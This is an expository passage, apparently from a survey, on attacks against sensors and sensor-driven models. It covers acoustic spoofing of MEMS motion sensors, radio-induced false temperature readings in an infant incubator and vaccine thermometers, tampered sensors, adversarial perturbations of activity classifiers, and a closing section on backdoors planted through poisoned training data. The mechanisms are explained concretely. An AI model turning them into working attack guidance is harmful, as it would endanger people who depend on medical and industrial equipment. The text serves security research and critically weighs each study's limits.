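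The same thing can happen in a building. Suppose one thermometer measures the office, another measures the corridor, and a third instrument measures how much warmer the office is than the corridor. If an attacker raises only the office reading by five degrees, the three readings no longer agree, and the residual rises by almost three degrees. If the attacker also raises the difference reading by five, the readings agree and the residual doesn't change. Raising only the two thermometer readings by five has the same effect. Liu and colleagues proved that with m meters and n unknown quantities, an attacker who controls any k meters can always find such a combination if k is greater than m − n. Here m is three and n is two, so any two instruments are enough.

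An attacker who can choose which meters to falsify often needs far fewer than half of them. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues usually needed only 10, less than 1 per cent, to shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount. The theorem about recovering the state with almost half of the sensors false does not rule out this attack, because a large grid has many local quantities that only a few meters measure. If an attacker controls all the meters that respond to one of these quantities, there are no correct readings to check the false ones against.

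Liu and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles to the attack. The attacker needs to know H, which normally only the control centre has and which changes with maintenance and equipment failures. Many of the meters are in protected substations. The proof also applies to a linear approximation of the grid that becomes less accurate for large systems, and experienced operators might notice that something is wrong. Some of these obstacles are much less serious in an office, where anybody who works there can see which thermometers share a room and can reach them. But the attacker still has to produce consistent changes in real sensors, which is easy for somebody who can rewrite the data but difficult for somebody using a loudspeaker or a radio transmitter.

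Although it has no matrix H, a learned anomaly detector has a similar weakness. Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* that an attacker can replace the true sequence of readings with a different one that is also normal. For example, a recording of a normal warm afternoon still looks normal to the detector when it is replayed on a cold morning. The error can be as large as the difference between the two most dissimilar sequences that the detector accepts.

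Their remedy is to predict each reading from earlier readings that seemed sound, and to discard any sensor whose reading is too far from the prediction. In simulations of vehicle positions with 40 of 50 sensors false, this was practically as accurate as an estimator given a list of the false sensors. The result is consistent with the theorem that recovery is impossible once half of the sensors are false. Fawzi and colleagues required recovery from any starting state, whereas a system that relies on its earlier readings already has a rough estimate of the vehicle's position.

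The attackers in that simulation didn't know about the defence and picked their false routes at random. An informed attacker would place every false reading just inside the same end of the accepted range, shifting the average without making any reading stand out. Fang and colleagues limit this with a further check that removes sensors when too many deviate from the prediction by a similar amount. They tested it on simulated sensors with independent noise. Real thermometers in one room all respond to the same sunshine or draught, so many may deviate together without an attack, and such a check has to allow for that.

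## Laboratory experiments on sensors: which false readings can be produced

An attacker can cross a model's decision boundary only if they can move a reading far enough. Researchers have measured how far readings move when they aim sound or radio waves at sensors in conditions where the correct reading is known. They have mostly used sound on motion sensors and radio waves on temperature sensors. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ordinary radio waves rarely affect MEMS chips because the conductors inside are only micrometres long, too short to pick them up.

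### How sound becomes a false acceleration

The mass and springs inside a MEMS accelerometer have a natural frequency,

f₀ = (1/2π)·√(k/m),

where k is the stiffness of the springs and m is the mass. Sound at this frequency pushes the mass in time with its own movement, as a parent pushes a child on a swing, so even small pushes build up to a large vibration. This is resonance. A manufacturer can raise f₀ above the range of likely sounds by making the springs stiffer, but the sensor then becomes less sensitive. A steady acceleration a displaces the mass by ma/k, which equals a/(2πf₀)². Raising the natural frequency tenfold therefore makes the mass move a hundred times less under the same true acceleration.

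Resonance alone makes the reading oscillate equally above and below the true value, so the average stays correct. Aliasing in the analog-to-digital converter or clipping in the amplifier can turn this oscillation into a steady false value.

Aliasing occurs because the converter samples the signal only at intervals. Suppose the mass completes exactly 20 vibrations between one sample and the next. Every sample then catches it at the same point of its swing, and the software receives a constant. In general, if the vibration has frequency F, the converter takes F_s samples per second and n is the whole number closest to F/F_s, the false signal appears in the data with frequency

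ε = F − n·F_s.

When ε is zero, the false acceleration is A·cos(φ), where A is the vibration's strength and φ is the point in its cycle when the samples are taken. The attacker doesn't know φ, so the same sound can add +A, −A or nothing. A low-pass filter in front of the converter should remove the vibration, but in many chips it lets some through.

Clipping occurs when the vibration exceeds the range of the amplifier. Suppose the vibration spends half its time at +3 g and half at −3 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the amplifier can represent only values from −2 g to +1 g. Its output then alternates between +1 g and −2 g, averaging −0.5 g. A good low-pass filter removes the alternation but lets the average through, so the software receives a steady −0.5 g. A real vibration rises and falls smoothly, so a louder sound pushes more of each cycle beyond the limits. The attacker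 can therefore adjust the false value by changing the volume and doesn't need to know when the converter takes its samples.

### Sound attacks on 20 accelerometers

Trippel and colleagues tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers, two chips of each. The chips lay still in a soundproofed chamber, 10 cm below a loudspeaker. The researchers counted a model as affected if sound changed the mean or the standard deviation of its readings by at least 0.1 g. The readings of 15 models fluctuated, which makes aliasing attacks possible, and 13 showed the steady shift that clipping produces. Most of the affected models had both weaknesses, and three of the 20 had neither. The largest false reading ranged from 0.13 g on the least affected model to 7.9 g on the most affected.

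To show that they could control the readings, the researchers made the output of motionless chips trace the word "WALNUT" on a graph. With aliasing, this worked for only one or two seconds on digital chips, because their sampling intervals are slightly irregular. It worked for tens of seconds on analogue chips connected to a converter with more accurate timing, which made them easier to attack. With clipping, they could control the output for as long as they played the sound.

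The two chips of each model behaved alike, which supports the assumption that an attacker can practise on a purchased copy. The device around the chip can also change the size of the false readings. One model produced false readings of up to 1.9 g on its own and 2 g inside a Samsung Galaxy S5, but only 0.4 g inside a Galaxy Note 3.

In one demonstration, a phone app controlled a toy car according to the phone's tilt. While the phone stood upright and still, its own loudspeaker played a sound file that made the car drive forwards, stop and reverse. The app used only one axis of the accelerometer and treated about 0 g as forwards, 0.3 g as stop and 1 g as backwards, so the false readings only had to be roughly right. The conditions also favoured the attack, because the researchers had put the file on the phone beforehand and the loudspeaker was in the same case as the sensor.

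In the other demonstration, a Fitbit One recorded 2,100 steps in about 40 minutes without moving. The steps earned 21 points in an online rewards scheme, but the researchers did not claim the points. The step counter counted the plain vibration as walking, so this attack needed neither a steady false value nor control over the waveform.

### Motion sensors inside finished products

Trippel and colleagues produced most of their controlled readings on bare chips wired to their own circuit board. In *Injected and Delivered*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018) attacked sensors inside finished products, where an attacker can't see the sampling times. They showed that a steady aliased value is hard to maintain in these products. If the sampling rate drifts by ΔF_s, the frequency of the false signal changes by −n·ΔF_s, where n is the number of vibrations between samples. With 100 vibrations between samples,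 a drift of 0.01 samples per second turns a constant false value into one that oscillates once per second.

Tu and colleagues used a lopsided oscillation as the false signal. Their main target was the gyroscope, whose errors add up in the calculated heading. An even oscillation with peak A doesn't change the heading over a full cycle, because the second half cancels the first. If the attacker silences the sound during every second half-cycle, the average false rotation is A/π, or about 32 per cent of the peak. If the attacker instead changes the pitch slightly at the right moments to keep the false signal from changing sign, the average rises to 2A/π, or about 64 per cent.

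In tests on motionless phones, the volume method achieved 15 per cent of the peak on an iPhone 5, and the pitch method achieved 58 per cent on an iPhone 7. In about 25 seconds, the iPhone 5 appeared to turn by 1,008 degrees and the iPhone 7 by 372 degrees. The iPhone 5 had the larger error, even though the volume method is less efficient, because its gyroscope responded about ten times as strongly to the sound.

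The researchers found that sound affected 23 of the 25 products they tested, which included self-balancing scooters, camera stabilisers, virtual reality headsets, power screwdrivers and phones. They could control 17, had very limited control over two and could only disrupt the other four. They call this kind of control "implicit control" because the attacker doesn't see the false reading but infers it from what the device does, and adjusts the sound accordingly. On one phone, an app running in the background used the built-in loudspeaker to rotate the view in a navigation app by more than a full turn in about half a minute, and then rotated it back.

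How long the error lasted depended on the product. Camera stabilisers use the measured direction of gravity to correct their orientation, so the error grew only until the correction balanced the attack. One screwdriver, which sets its motor speed from its calculated heading, has no such correction, so the false heading remained after the sound stopped and the motor kept turning.

The test conditions favored the attacker. The scooters had their wheels off the ground and carried no rider, whose movements might have counteracted the attack. The attacker usually needed 10 to 60 seconds to tune the sound by hand while watching the device, which would be difficult with a moving target. After a minute or two, the attacker had to adjust the sound again because the sensor's sampling rate drifted, although a program with access to the sensor readings could do this automatically.

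Distance also limited the attacks, with sound having an observable effect at up to 7.8 metres. The researchers estimate that to control the readings, the loudspeaker had to be within about a half or a third of the maximum distance for each product, and for some phones that maximum was less than a metre. Range has hardly improved since then. In 2025, Xiao and colleagues put the longest demonstrated range for sound attacks on sensors other than microphones at 7.7 metres.

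### Attacks on a filter that combines sensors

Many devices use a Kalman filter to combine readings from their motion sensors. The filter repeatedly predicts a quantity and corrects the prediction with a measurement. According to IEEE Spectrum's *New security technology detects attacks on sensors controlling numerous applications*, most drones compare their gyroscope with the combined data from an accelerometer and a magnetometer. The two normally agree closely, and the filter corrects small differences.

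Suppose a drone updates its estimated tilt θ 100 times a second. It first uses the rotation rate ω from the gyroscope to predict the new tilt, and then moves part of the way towards the tilt θ_acc that the accelerometer derives from gravity:

θ_pred = θ + ω·Δt

θ_new = θ_pred + K·(θ_acc − θ_pred).

Here Δt is the time between updates, and K is a weight between 0 and 1. A real Kalman filter calculates K from the expected errors of the prediction and the measurement, but this example keeps it at 0.01.

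If an attacker makes a level, motionless gyroscope report a rotation of 10 degrees per second, each update adds 0.1 degrees of false tilt and removes 1 per cent of the error so far. The estimate settles at about 10 degrees, where the two effects balance, as they did in the camera stabilisers. If the attacker instead falsifies only the accelerometer, making it report a tilt of 10 degrees, the estimate is wrong by about 6 degrees after one second and by almost 10 degrees after five. A false signal from either sensor is therefore enough to make the estimate wrong. Unlike a majority vote or a median, this kind of filter blends every reading into the result, so a correct reading can reduce the effect of a false one but cannot remove it.

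In the 2018 attack on combined orientation estimates mentioned earlier, Nashimoto and colleagues spoofed the one sensor that dominated the result. The dominant sensor can also change over time. Xiao and colleagues describe a similar attack on the positioning of self-driving cars, in which false satellite signals dominated the estimate when the lidar and motion readings were most uncertain. An attacker who can recognise such a moment may need much less control over the readings than the filter's average weights suggest.

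*ConfuSense* (2025) describes an attack that sends messages over a drone's internal wiring to change the sensors' settings, instead of falsifying individual readings. This stalled the drone's Kalman filter and could make the drone crash or drift more than 30 metres off course. The attack requires no sound, but it belongs with attacks through compromised devices and networks because the attacker must first gain access to the wiring.

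### How radio waves become a false temperature

A thermometer's wires can pick up a radio signal, but the signal oscillates far too fast to resemble a temperature. It becomes one through rectification, which occurs because the transistors in an amplifier don't respond in exact proportion to the voltage. For a small added voltage v, the change in current is approximately

Δi = a·v + b·v²,

where a and b depend on the transistor. If the radio signal adds v = V·cos(ωt), the first term averages to zero. The second is always positive if b is positive, because squaring removes the minus sign:

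b·V²·cos²(ωt) = ½·b·V² + ½·b·V²·cos(2ωt).

Later stages of the circuit remove most of the oscillating terms, but the constant term ½·b·V² remains and changes the temperature reading. Doubling the amplitude V quadruples this offset. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe the same effect in other components with a nonlinear response, and add that the diodes protecting a converter from static electricity can also shift its input.

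The power of a radio signal is proportional to the square of its amplitude, so the offset is proportional to the power that reaches the circuit. In open space, this power falls with the square of the distance. Halving the distance should therefore quadruple the offset, but this holds only for weak signals. In *Trick or Heat?*, Tu and colleagues raised an incubator's reading by up to 4.2 °C from two metres and 8.5 °C from one metre, which is only about double. In direct tests on a circuit, they also found that the offset grew more slowly as the signal became stronger.

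The offset can go in either direction, depending on the circuit and the frequency of the signal. From a metre away, the researchers could vary the signal's strength precisely enough to trace the word "HI" in the temperature readings of one type of thermocouple. An unshielded thermocouple read 56 °C too low when the signal came from three metres away and 909 °C too low when it came from 10 cm. The second reading is below absolute zero, so even a crude range check would reject it.

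### The incubator and other temperature-controlled devices

The most serious demonstration used an infant incubator, which adjusts its heating according to a thermistor on the baby's skin. When Tu and colleagues made the skin reading too low, the incubator heated its cabin to 38.5 °C in less than 10 minutes. When they made it too high, the cabin cooled below 32 °C in about half an hour and eventually reached 29 °C. The attack worked from up to 1.9 metres away for heating and up to one metre away for cooling.

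No temperature alarm sounded in either case. One of the incubator's alarms compares the skin reading with the chosen temperature, but the controller adjusts the heating to make the two agree, even when the reading is false. Another alarm uses a separate air sensor, but it only sounds above 38.5 °C. The incubator had no automatic alarm for a cold cabin, which cooled to near room temperature. A nurse could still have found the error by measuring the baby's temperature with another thermometer.

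The researchers also falsified readings in other equipment:

- From half a metre, they made a thermometer of the kind used to monitor vaccines read 49 °C or 20 °C when the true temperature was 26 °C. Such an error could make staff discard good vaccines or keep spoiled ones.
- From a metre, they made a laboratory oven read 5.6 °C too high. At 10 cm the error was as much as 42 °C upwards but less than 3 °C downwards, so an attacker could make this oven too cold much more easily than too hot.
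- In a metal test chamber, the same signal shifted two thermocouples in a similar way, although they were in different places and one was behind a metal panel.
- A 3D printer showed a temperature 10 °C too high, without an error message. A signal at another frequency made it report a disconnected part instead.

The test chamber experiment shows that a second sensor may not help, because sensors with similar circuits can shift together when the same radio signal reaches them. Marzullo's method for tolerating sensors that give false readings assumes that they fail independently, which is not true in this case.

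In these experiments, the type of temperature sensor did not reliably predict its vulnerability. Radio waves from an antenna produced no stable error in a resistance temperature device connected to an amplifier board, but they made a commercial temperature controller with the same type of sensor read up to 32.9 °C too high from two metres away. Inside the incubator, the skin sensor was off by several degrees from a metre away, whereas the air sensor was off by only about 1.5 °C from 20 cm. The wiring, the amplifier and the case made more difference than the sensing element. Metal shielding reduces the effect and a separate detector can reveal the radio signal, but gaps around screens, buttons and air vents can still let the signal in.

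The equipment also limits who could carry out such an attack. Xiao and colleagues put the equipment for the temperature experiments in their most expensive category, above 10,000 dollars, and class it as a fixed installation. Tu and colleagues used laboratory equipment in their experiments but believe that an attacker could build a hand-held transmitter. Xiao and colleagues agree that many attacks use more elaborate equipment than necessary.

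### Sensors altered before the attack

All of these attacks depend on an existing weakness. In *SenTrojan*, Wang and colleagues instead altered the sensor beforehand to create or enlarge the weakness. They tested this on a temperature sensor that controls a power outlet. Before the alteration, radio interference could shift the reading by −2.2 to +5.6 °C. They then lengthened the sensor wire so that it picked up radio waves better, which widened the range to between −11.6 and +27.1 °C without adding electronic components.

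To test motion sensors, the researchers altered the power supply or bias of the amplifier in two accelerometers that measure tilt, so that the amplifier clipped one side of the vibration more than the other. Sound then produced errors of up to 159 degrees in one model and 26 degrees in the other, while unaltered sensors showed no error under the same sound. Trippel and colleagues also tested the less affected model, one of 20 in their 2017 study, and found that sound made its readings fluctuate but did not produce a steady shift. The alteration added the uneven clipping needed for a steady shift, so a sensor that passes a test for clipping may not be safe if somebody can modify it afterwards.

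The alterations didn't always give precise control. In repeated tests of the tilt sensors, the researchers counted an attempt as successful if the false reading was within 20 per cent of a reference value. For an error of 159 degrees, that allows a difference of about 32 degrees either way. In another design, light reaching a hidden photodiode locked a thermometer at a low value chosen in advance. The attacker gets only one false value but doesn't have to stay nearby to maintain it.

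### Distance, precision and duration

The table compares the control these experiments achieved. The distances are not directly comparable, because some are for any measurable effect and others only for a useful one.

| Attack | Distance | Precision | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and aliasing, Trippel and colleagues | 10 cm | A chosen waveform, if the attacker can watch the output | 1–2 seconds on digital chips; up to about 30 seconds on some sensors |
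| Sound and clipping, Trippel and colleagues | 10 cm, or from the phone's own loudspeaker | A chosen waveform of up to about 1 g from lowest to highest | As long as the sound continues |
| Sound on finished products, *Injected and Delivered* | Up to 7.8 m for any effect; roughly a half or a third of the maximum for control | Direction and approximate speed of a false rotation | A minute or two before the attacker has to retune |
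| Radio waves on thermometers, *Trick or Heat?* | From 25 cm to an estimated 16 m for an error of half a degree | A chosen waveform on a thermocouple; errors of several degrees in finished devices | Long enough to cool an incubator for half an hour |
| Thermometer with a hidden light trigger, Wang and colleagues | 1 m | One value chosen in advance | Until somebody resets the sensor |

The estimate of 16 metres comes from extrapolating indoor measurements, so nobody has shown an effect at that distance. It is also for an error of half a degree, which may be too small to change any decision. Xiao and colleagues warn more generally that researchers tend to choose favourable conditions, which can make attacks seem more practical than they are.

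An attacker who controls a motion sensor for two seconds can falsify a complete one-second window of data, but changing a ten-minute temperature average takes a much longer attack or a much larger error. The precision of the false readings may matter little, as the false Fitbit steps show.

### From a forced reading to a model's decision

These experiments show that an attacker can force certain sensors to report false values under the tested conditions. They provide much less evidence about learned models, because the toy car, the incubator and most of the other products respond to readings through fairly simple rules. For example, the toy car's app sends the command to drive forwards once it receives a reading near 0 g. A classifier for human activity may compare movements along three axes over time, so making the readings from one axis trace a word doesn't show that an attacker can make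 the readings from all three resemble squats.

In the occupancy model from the previous section, the temperature reading had to be more than 7 °C too high to make the empty office look occupied. Wang and colleagues raised the reading of their unaltered sensor by at most 5.6 °C, which would not be enough. The 27.1 °C error in the altered sensor would be enough, unless the software rejected such a high reading. To hide the person at work, the reading had to be only about 0.8 °C too low, so even the unaltered sensor's error of −2.2 °C would be enough.

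The effect of a false reading on the output is harder to predict for a deep network than for a simpler system. Xiao and colleagues report that learned models are often unaffected by noise and partial corruption that would mislead a simpler system. But attackers can also optimise the physical signal to find one that causes errors in a particular model. To measure the effect, researchers must connect the attacked sensor to a trained model or, if the aim is to poison a model through an accelerometer, train it on the false readings.

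## Experiments on recorded data: altering sensor values before classification

Most researchers who study how trained models respond to false readings leave out the physical sensor. They take a public dataset of recordings, train a classifier on part of it, alter values in the rest within a set limit, and count how often the output changes. The recordings come with the correct answers, and other researchers can repeat the test. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (2024) calls this kind of attack logical access, meaning the attacker can edit the classifier's input directly. An attacker with only physical access has to alter the readings through the sensor's surroundings.

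### How a gradient attack chooses the changes

An attacker who knows the model can calculate in which direction to change each recorded value. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

Here x is the list of recorded values and x′ the altered list. J is the loss, a number that is small when the model is confident in the correct class y and grows as the output gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each value, and the sign function keeps only whether that rate is positive or negative. Each value therefore moves by the full limit ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

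The earlier example of a linear model with 150 acceleration values shows why this works. An error of 0.1 in each value moved the score by 3 because the sign of each error was chosen to push the score in the same direction. The weights of a linear model determine these signs directly, but the slopes in a deep network change with the input, so the basic iterative method takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the target class and subtracts the change instead of adding it.

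In *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), a network classified a recording of someone standing as "standing" before the attack and "walking" after it, each time with a probability above 99.99 per cent. The share of recordings that the attack could push into any wrong class ranged from 21 to 100 per cent, depending on the activity. The network also misclassified 18.5 per cent of unaltered recordings of people sitting, so some of the errors under attack might have occurred anyway.

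### An attacker who controls only the ankle sensor

In most of these experiments, the attacker can change every input. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022), in *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*, let the attacker control only one of three sensor devices. They used MHEALTH, a dataset of ten people doing twelve activities, such as standing, cycling and jogging. Each person wore devices on the chest, right wrist and left ankle. All three contained an accelerometer. The chest device also recorded the heart's electrical activity, and the other two also had a gyroscope and a magnetometer. Nine of the 23 data channels came from the ankle device.

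The classifier was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes readings in order and retains information from earlier ones. The researchers trained it on data from eight people and used the other two as victims. Each input was a window of 500 readings, covering ten seconds. Without an attack, the classifier recognised at least 93 per cent of the windows for every activity.

The attacker knows the classifier and can read and change the ankle data, but can't see the chest and wrist data. Kurniawan and colleagues trained a second network, called a generator, to choose the changes. It receives the ankle readings and outputs the amounts to add to them so that the classifier outputs the target activity.

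Training the generator requires real or estimated readings from the other sensors at the same time. In the case most favourable to the attacker, these were the victims' real chest and wrist readings. In the other cases, they were estimates from a network that had learned from five or three other people how chest and wrist readings relate to ankle readings. During the attack, the generator always received only the ankle data.

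When the attacker had full prior knowledge of the other sensors, every attempt to make raising the arms look like bending the knees succeeded. Making jogging look like running was among the hardest tasks, although the two movements are similar. Even for the hardest pair of activities, more than half of the attempts succeeded. The success rate fell when the attacker's knowledge came from five people, and fell further when it came from three. With knowledge from three people, the attacker could still usually make raising the arms look like walking, but most attempts to make it look like jogging or jumping failed.

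Random noise could not explain the results with full knowledge, although Kurniawan and colleagues did not compare their attack with it. Each activity has eleven possible wrong labels. Noise that ignores the target can produce only one label at a time, so its success rates for the eleven targets add up to at most 100 per cent, an average of at most about 9 per cent. The generator achieved more than 50 per cent for every target.

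The choice of device matters more. When the researchers trained a separate classifier on each device, the ankle classifier recognised 88 to 99 per cent of the windows for every activity. The chest classifier recognised only 48 per cent of standing windows, and the wrist classifier only 53 per cent of walking windows. The attacker therefore controlled the most informative device, the one on the ankle, and the same attack might work much less well through the chest or wrist. The researchers had also trained the generator on ankle recordings of the same two people targeted in the attack.

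#### How genuine readings can support a false output

To find out which readings were responsible for the wrong outputs, the researchers used integrated gradients, a method for dividing a model's output among its inputs. The contribution of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα,

where f is the model's score for a class, x the actual input and b a neutral baseline, such as all zeros. As α rises from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value. The integral averages the slope for input i along the way. The contributions of all the inputs add up to the difference between the score at x and the score at the baseline.

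Suppose a model's score for "walking" is A × W, where A measures a walking rhythm at the ankle and W measures one at the wrist. If someone stands still and swings an arm, A = 0 and W = 0.8, so the score and both sensors' contributions are zero. If an attacker then raises A to 1, the score becomes 0.8, and integrated gradients assign 0.4 to each sensor. The wrist reading therefore accounts for half of the false output, even though the attacker did not alter it.

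Kurniawan and colleagues found the same effect in some of their attacks. The false ankle signal changed how the model used the true readings from the other devices, so that they counted towards the target activity. The attacker needs fairly accurate knowledge of those readings to do this, which helps explain why attacks succeeded less often when the attacker had learned from fewer people. The ankle readings themselves had the greatest influence in the attack that made raising the arms look like walking, which still worked when the attacker had learned from three people.

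The false signals also did not resemble ordinary recordings of the target activity, because the generator was trained only to change the classifier's output. A check that compares signals from the three devices might detect the false ones, although an attacker could train the generator to evade it.

An attacker who controls only some of the devices can also succeed more often by choosing when to act. In *Adversarial Machine Learning based Partial-model Attack in IoT* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), an attacker who controlled 8 of 20 simulated devices changed a two-way decision in up to 83 per cent of attempts. The attacker did not know the decision rule but learned from its past outputs, and attacked only in selected rounds. The success rate excludes the rounds in which the attacker did nothing, so it is not directly comparable with a rate that covers every window. The simulated readings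 also came from simple random distributions, which lack the complicated relationship between readings from a moving ankle and a moving wrist.

### Transfer to other models, people and sensor positions

An attacker who doesn't know the target model can compute changes to sensor readings on their own model and then try them on the target. Changes that work on both models are called transferable. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, tested transferability on MHEALTH and two other datasets, UCI and Daily Log. For UCI, 30 people did six activities in a laboratory with a smartphone at the waist. For Daily Log, seven people went about their normal day.

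The researchers computed changes to sensor readings using a small neural network, then tested them on five other kinds of classifier, including decision trees and logistic regression. On the UCI dataset, the basic iterative method caused errors in nearly every case on the original network and in 84 to 90 per cent of cases on the other five. When the changes were designed to produce the output "sitting", success on the other five fell to between 25 and 42 per cent. On the Daily Log dataset, success on the other five was 52 to 80 per cent for any wrong output and at most about 6 per cent for "sitting". Daily Log's everyday recordings are less uniform than UCI's laboratory ones, so different models may learn different patterns from them.

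These figures are less impressive because the changes were large. Sah and Ghasemzadeh rescaled all values to lie between −1 and 1 and let each one change by up to 0.5, a quarter of the full range. For an accelerometer whose recordings run from −2 g to +2 g, that would be 1 g, the acceleration due to gravity. The values changed in this experiment were 45 features of each window, rather than the readings themselves. Changing each feature separately can produce a combination that no series of readings has, such as a mean higher than the maximum.

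Small changes designed for one model often failed on another. The Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest change that will alter a model's output, caused the original UCI network to misclassify the data every time, but it succeeded in only 8 per cent of cases against a support vector classifier, another common type of model. A change that barely crosses one model's decision boundary may not cross another's.

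Researchers disagree about which attacks transfer best between networks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Systems for User Identification* (2020), which tested models that recognise phone users from motion data, all four attack methods caused errors in nearly 100 per cent of cases on the network for which the researchers had computed the changes. On other networks, the fast gradient sign method did poorly, and the most damaging method altered only the most influential values. Sah and Ghasemzadeh found the opposite order. They allowed large changes, which may have favoured the fast gradient sign method because it alters every value at once, but the two studies also differ in their models, data and tasks.

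Sah and Ghasemzadeh tested whether attacks transfer between people by training one network on half of the people in each dataset and a second on the other half. Changes to sensor readings computed on the first network often caused some error in the second, but attempts to produce a chosen activity failed in all three datasets. An attacker who trains on volunteers may therefore be able to disrupt a stranger's activity record but not control what it shows.

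The results for sensor positions are harder to interpret. Changes computed for a wrist model made a chest model output "sitting" in up to 80 per cent of cases. When changes computed for a chest model were applied to an ankle model, targeted attacks almost never worked, and untargeted ones worked in at most 40 per cent of cases. Sah and Ghasemzadeh attribute the difference to the distance between the sensors. But the ankle and wrist sensors are also far apart, and changes computed for an ankle model caused errors in a wrist model in up to 98 per cent of cases.

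A more basic problem is that the test altered chest recordings, and the ankle model classified only 19 per cent of unaltered chest recordings correctly. An attacker who wanted any wrong output could therefore send the ankle model unaltered chest data. A realistic attacker would alter genuine ankle data, which this experiment did not do.

According to *GENADA* (2026), changes that transfer between models and stay consistent over time are still an active research problem. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) notes that many methods for attacking an unknown model need feedback from that model, which a security system may not provide.

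### False temperatures in engine records

Predictive-maintenance models estimate how long a machine will run before it fails. In *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things*, Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019) attacked three such models using C-MAPSS, a dataset of turbofan engines wearing out. NASA generated the data with an engine simulator, but researchers use them much like recordings. The attacker falsified readings from three of each engine's 21 sensors, two measuring temperature (T24 and T50) and one measuring pressure (P30).

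The attack began after 130 cycles of operation, when wear typically becomes noticeable, and lasted either 20 cycles or until the end of the engine's life. The table gives the typical error (root mean square error, in cycles) in the predicted remaining life of 37 engines. A convolutional neural network (CNN) looks for short patterns in the data, and a gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler relative of the LSTM. The figures are for attacks in which the false amounts varied at random within a narrow range.

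| Model | Untouched readings | False for 20 cycles | False to the end of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 7.5 | 46.9 | 139.2 |
| GRU | 5.4 | 19.3 | 43.8 |

For one engine, the GRU's estimate jumped to around 200 cycles while the true remaining life was falling below 100. An engineer who trusted the estimate would postpone maintenance. The CNN's estimate rose above the engine's initial life expectancy, which an engineer would be more likely to recognise as a fault. After the 20-cycle attack, the estimates took more than 45 cycles to recover because the models' long input series still contained the false readings.

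Mode and colleagues report that the false amounts were 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the reading. At 1,000 degrees, that is at most half a degree, and ordinary thermocouples can be off by more than that without an attack. A model that misjudges an engine's life by 139 cycles because of such a small error would be unreliable on any real engine. The experiment therefore shows that these models are fragile, but it can't separate the danger of attacks from the danger of poor calibration.

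Accuracy on clean data also did not predict resistance to the attack. The most accurate GRU took series of 80 cycles as input and had an error of 5.4 on clean data. A version that took 70 cycles had a larger error, 6.9, but the attack affected it least of the four versions tested.

These attackers added small amounts to the sensor readings without using the model's gradient. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020) applied the fast gradient sign and basic iterative methods to the same kind of prediction. The iterative method kept the false readings closer to the originals but took more computing time.

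### Learned changes compared with random noise

Noise can also cause errors, so an attack is notable only if it is more effective than noise of a similar size. *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) makes this comparison on UCI, MotionSense and a gait dataset. MotionSense contains phone recordings of 24 people doing six activities. The gait dataset contains pairs of walking recordings from 118 people, and the classifier decides whether both recordings in a pair come from the same person.

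The generator produces a different change for each recording and learns to keep the changes small. The table gives the attack success rate, with the average change per value in brackets.

| Change to the readings | Gait | MotionSense | UCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise between −1 and +1 | 7% (0.5) | 20% (0.5) | 67% (0.5) |
| 1 added to positive readings, subtracted from negative ones | 39% (1.0) | 72% (1.0) | 67% (1.0) |
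| Zero in place of some readings | 14% (1.92) | 3% (0.61) | 2% (0.28) |
| Learned change | 91% (0.22) | 98% (0.08) | 97% (0.09) |

On the gait data and MotionSense, the learned changes were much smaller than the noise but far more effective. On UCI, the classifier was about 94 per cent accurate on clean data, but noise alone caused an error in two-thirds of cases, so some of its weakness there is ordinary sensitivity to noise.

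In these experiments, the generator learned from 70 per cent of the classifier's own training data. Chathoth and Lee also trained it on recordings that were not used to train the classifier. With a tenth of the dataset, the generator still succeeded in 95 per cent of cases on MotionSense and 96 per cent on UCI, but the average change rose to 0.77 and 0.74. These changes were larger than those made by random noise, so the attack was no longer the subtler method. On the gait data, success fell to 54 per cent.

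The attacker in Chathoth and Lee's experiment has more access than the term "black-box" implies. They assume that the attacker sees only the classifier's outputs, but they train the generator using the gradient of a loss that depends on those outputs. Calculating that gradient normally requires access to the classifier's internals. An attacker who gets only labels from an online service would have to estimate the gradient with many queries or use a substitute model.

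### Backdoors in activity recognition

In a backdoor attack, the attacker interferes with training so that the model gives a chosen output when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input, and works normally otherwise. Chathoth and Lee call their method a backdoor attack, but in the usual terminology it is an evasion attack, because they alter neither the training data nor the model.

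Briston, Kosyk and Kuniyih (2026), in *CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition*, planted a backdoor during training. Developers often have too few recordings of some groups, such as elderly people. They can generate artificial ones with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data and which a text description can guide. The attacker manipulates this description, for example by pairing a walking recording with the words "An old man is running", and the activity classifier then learns from the misleading data.

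With 10 per cent of the samples poisoned, the attack succeeded in more than 80 per cent of attempts. On clean data, the model's F1-score, which combines missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1, fell only slightly, from 0.99 to 0.96 on recordings of car assembly workers, from 0.93 to 0.87 on everyday activities and from 0.95 to 0.90 on hand gestures. A developer might notice the larger drops by comparing the model with a clean one, but could otherwise easily mistake them for a limitation of the artificial data.

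The attacker needs access to the training process and later to the input, which they pass through the same diffusion model to insert the trigger. Briston and colleagues do not compare the backdoored classifier's outputs with those of a clean classifier given the same altered input. Since the diffusion model can make readings from one activity resemble those from another, some of the wrong outputs might occur without a backdoor.

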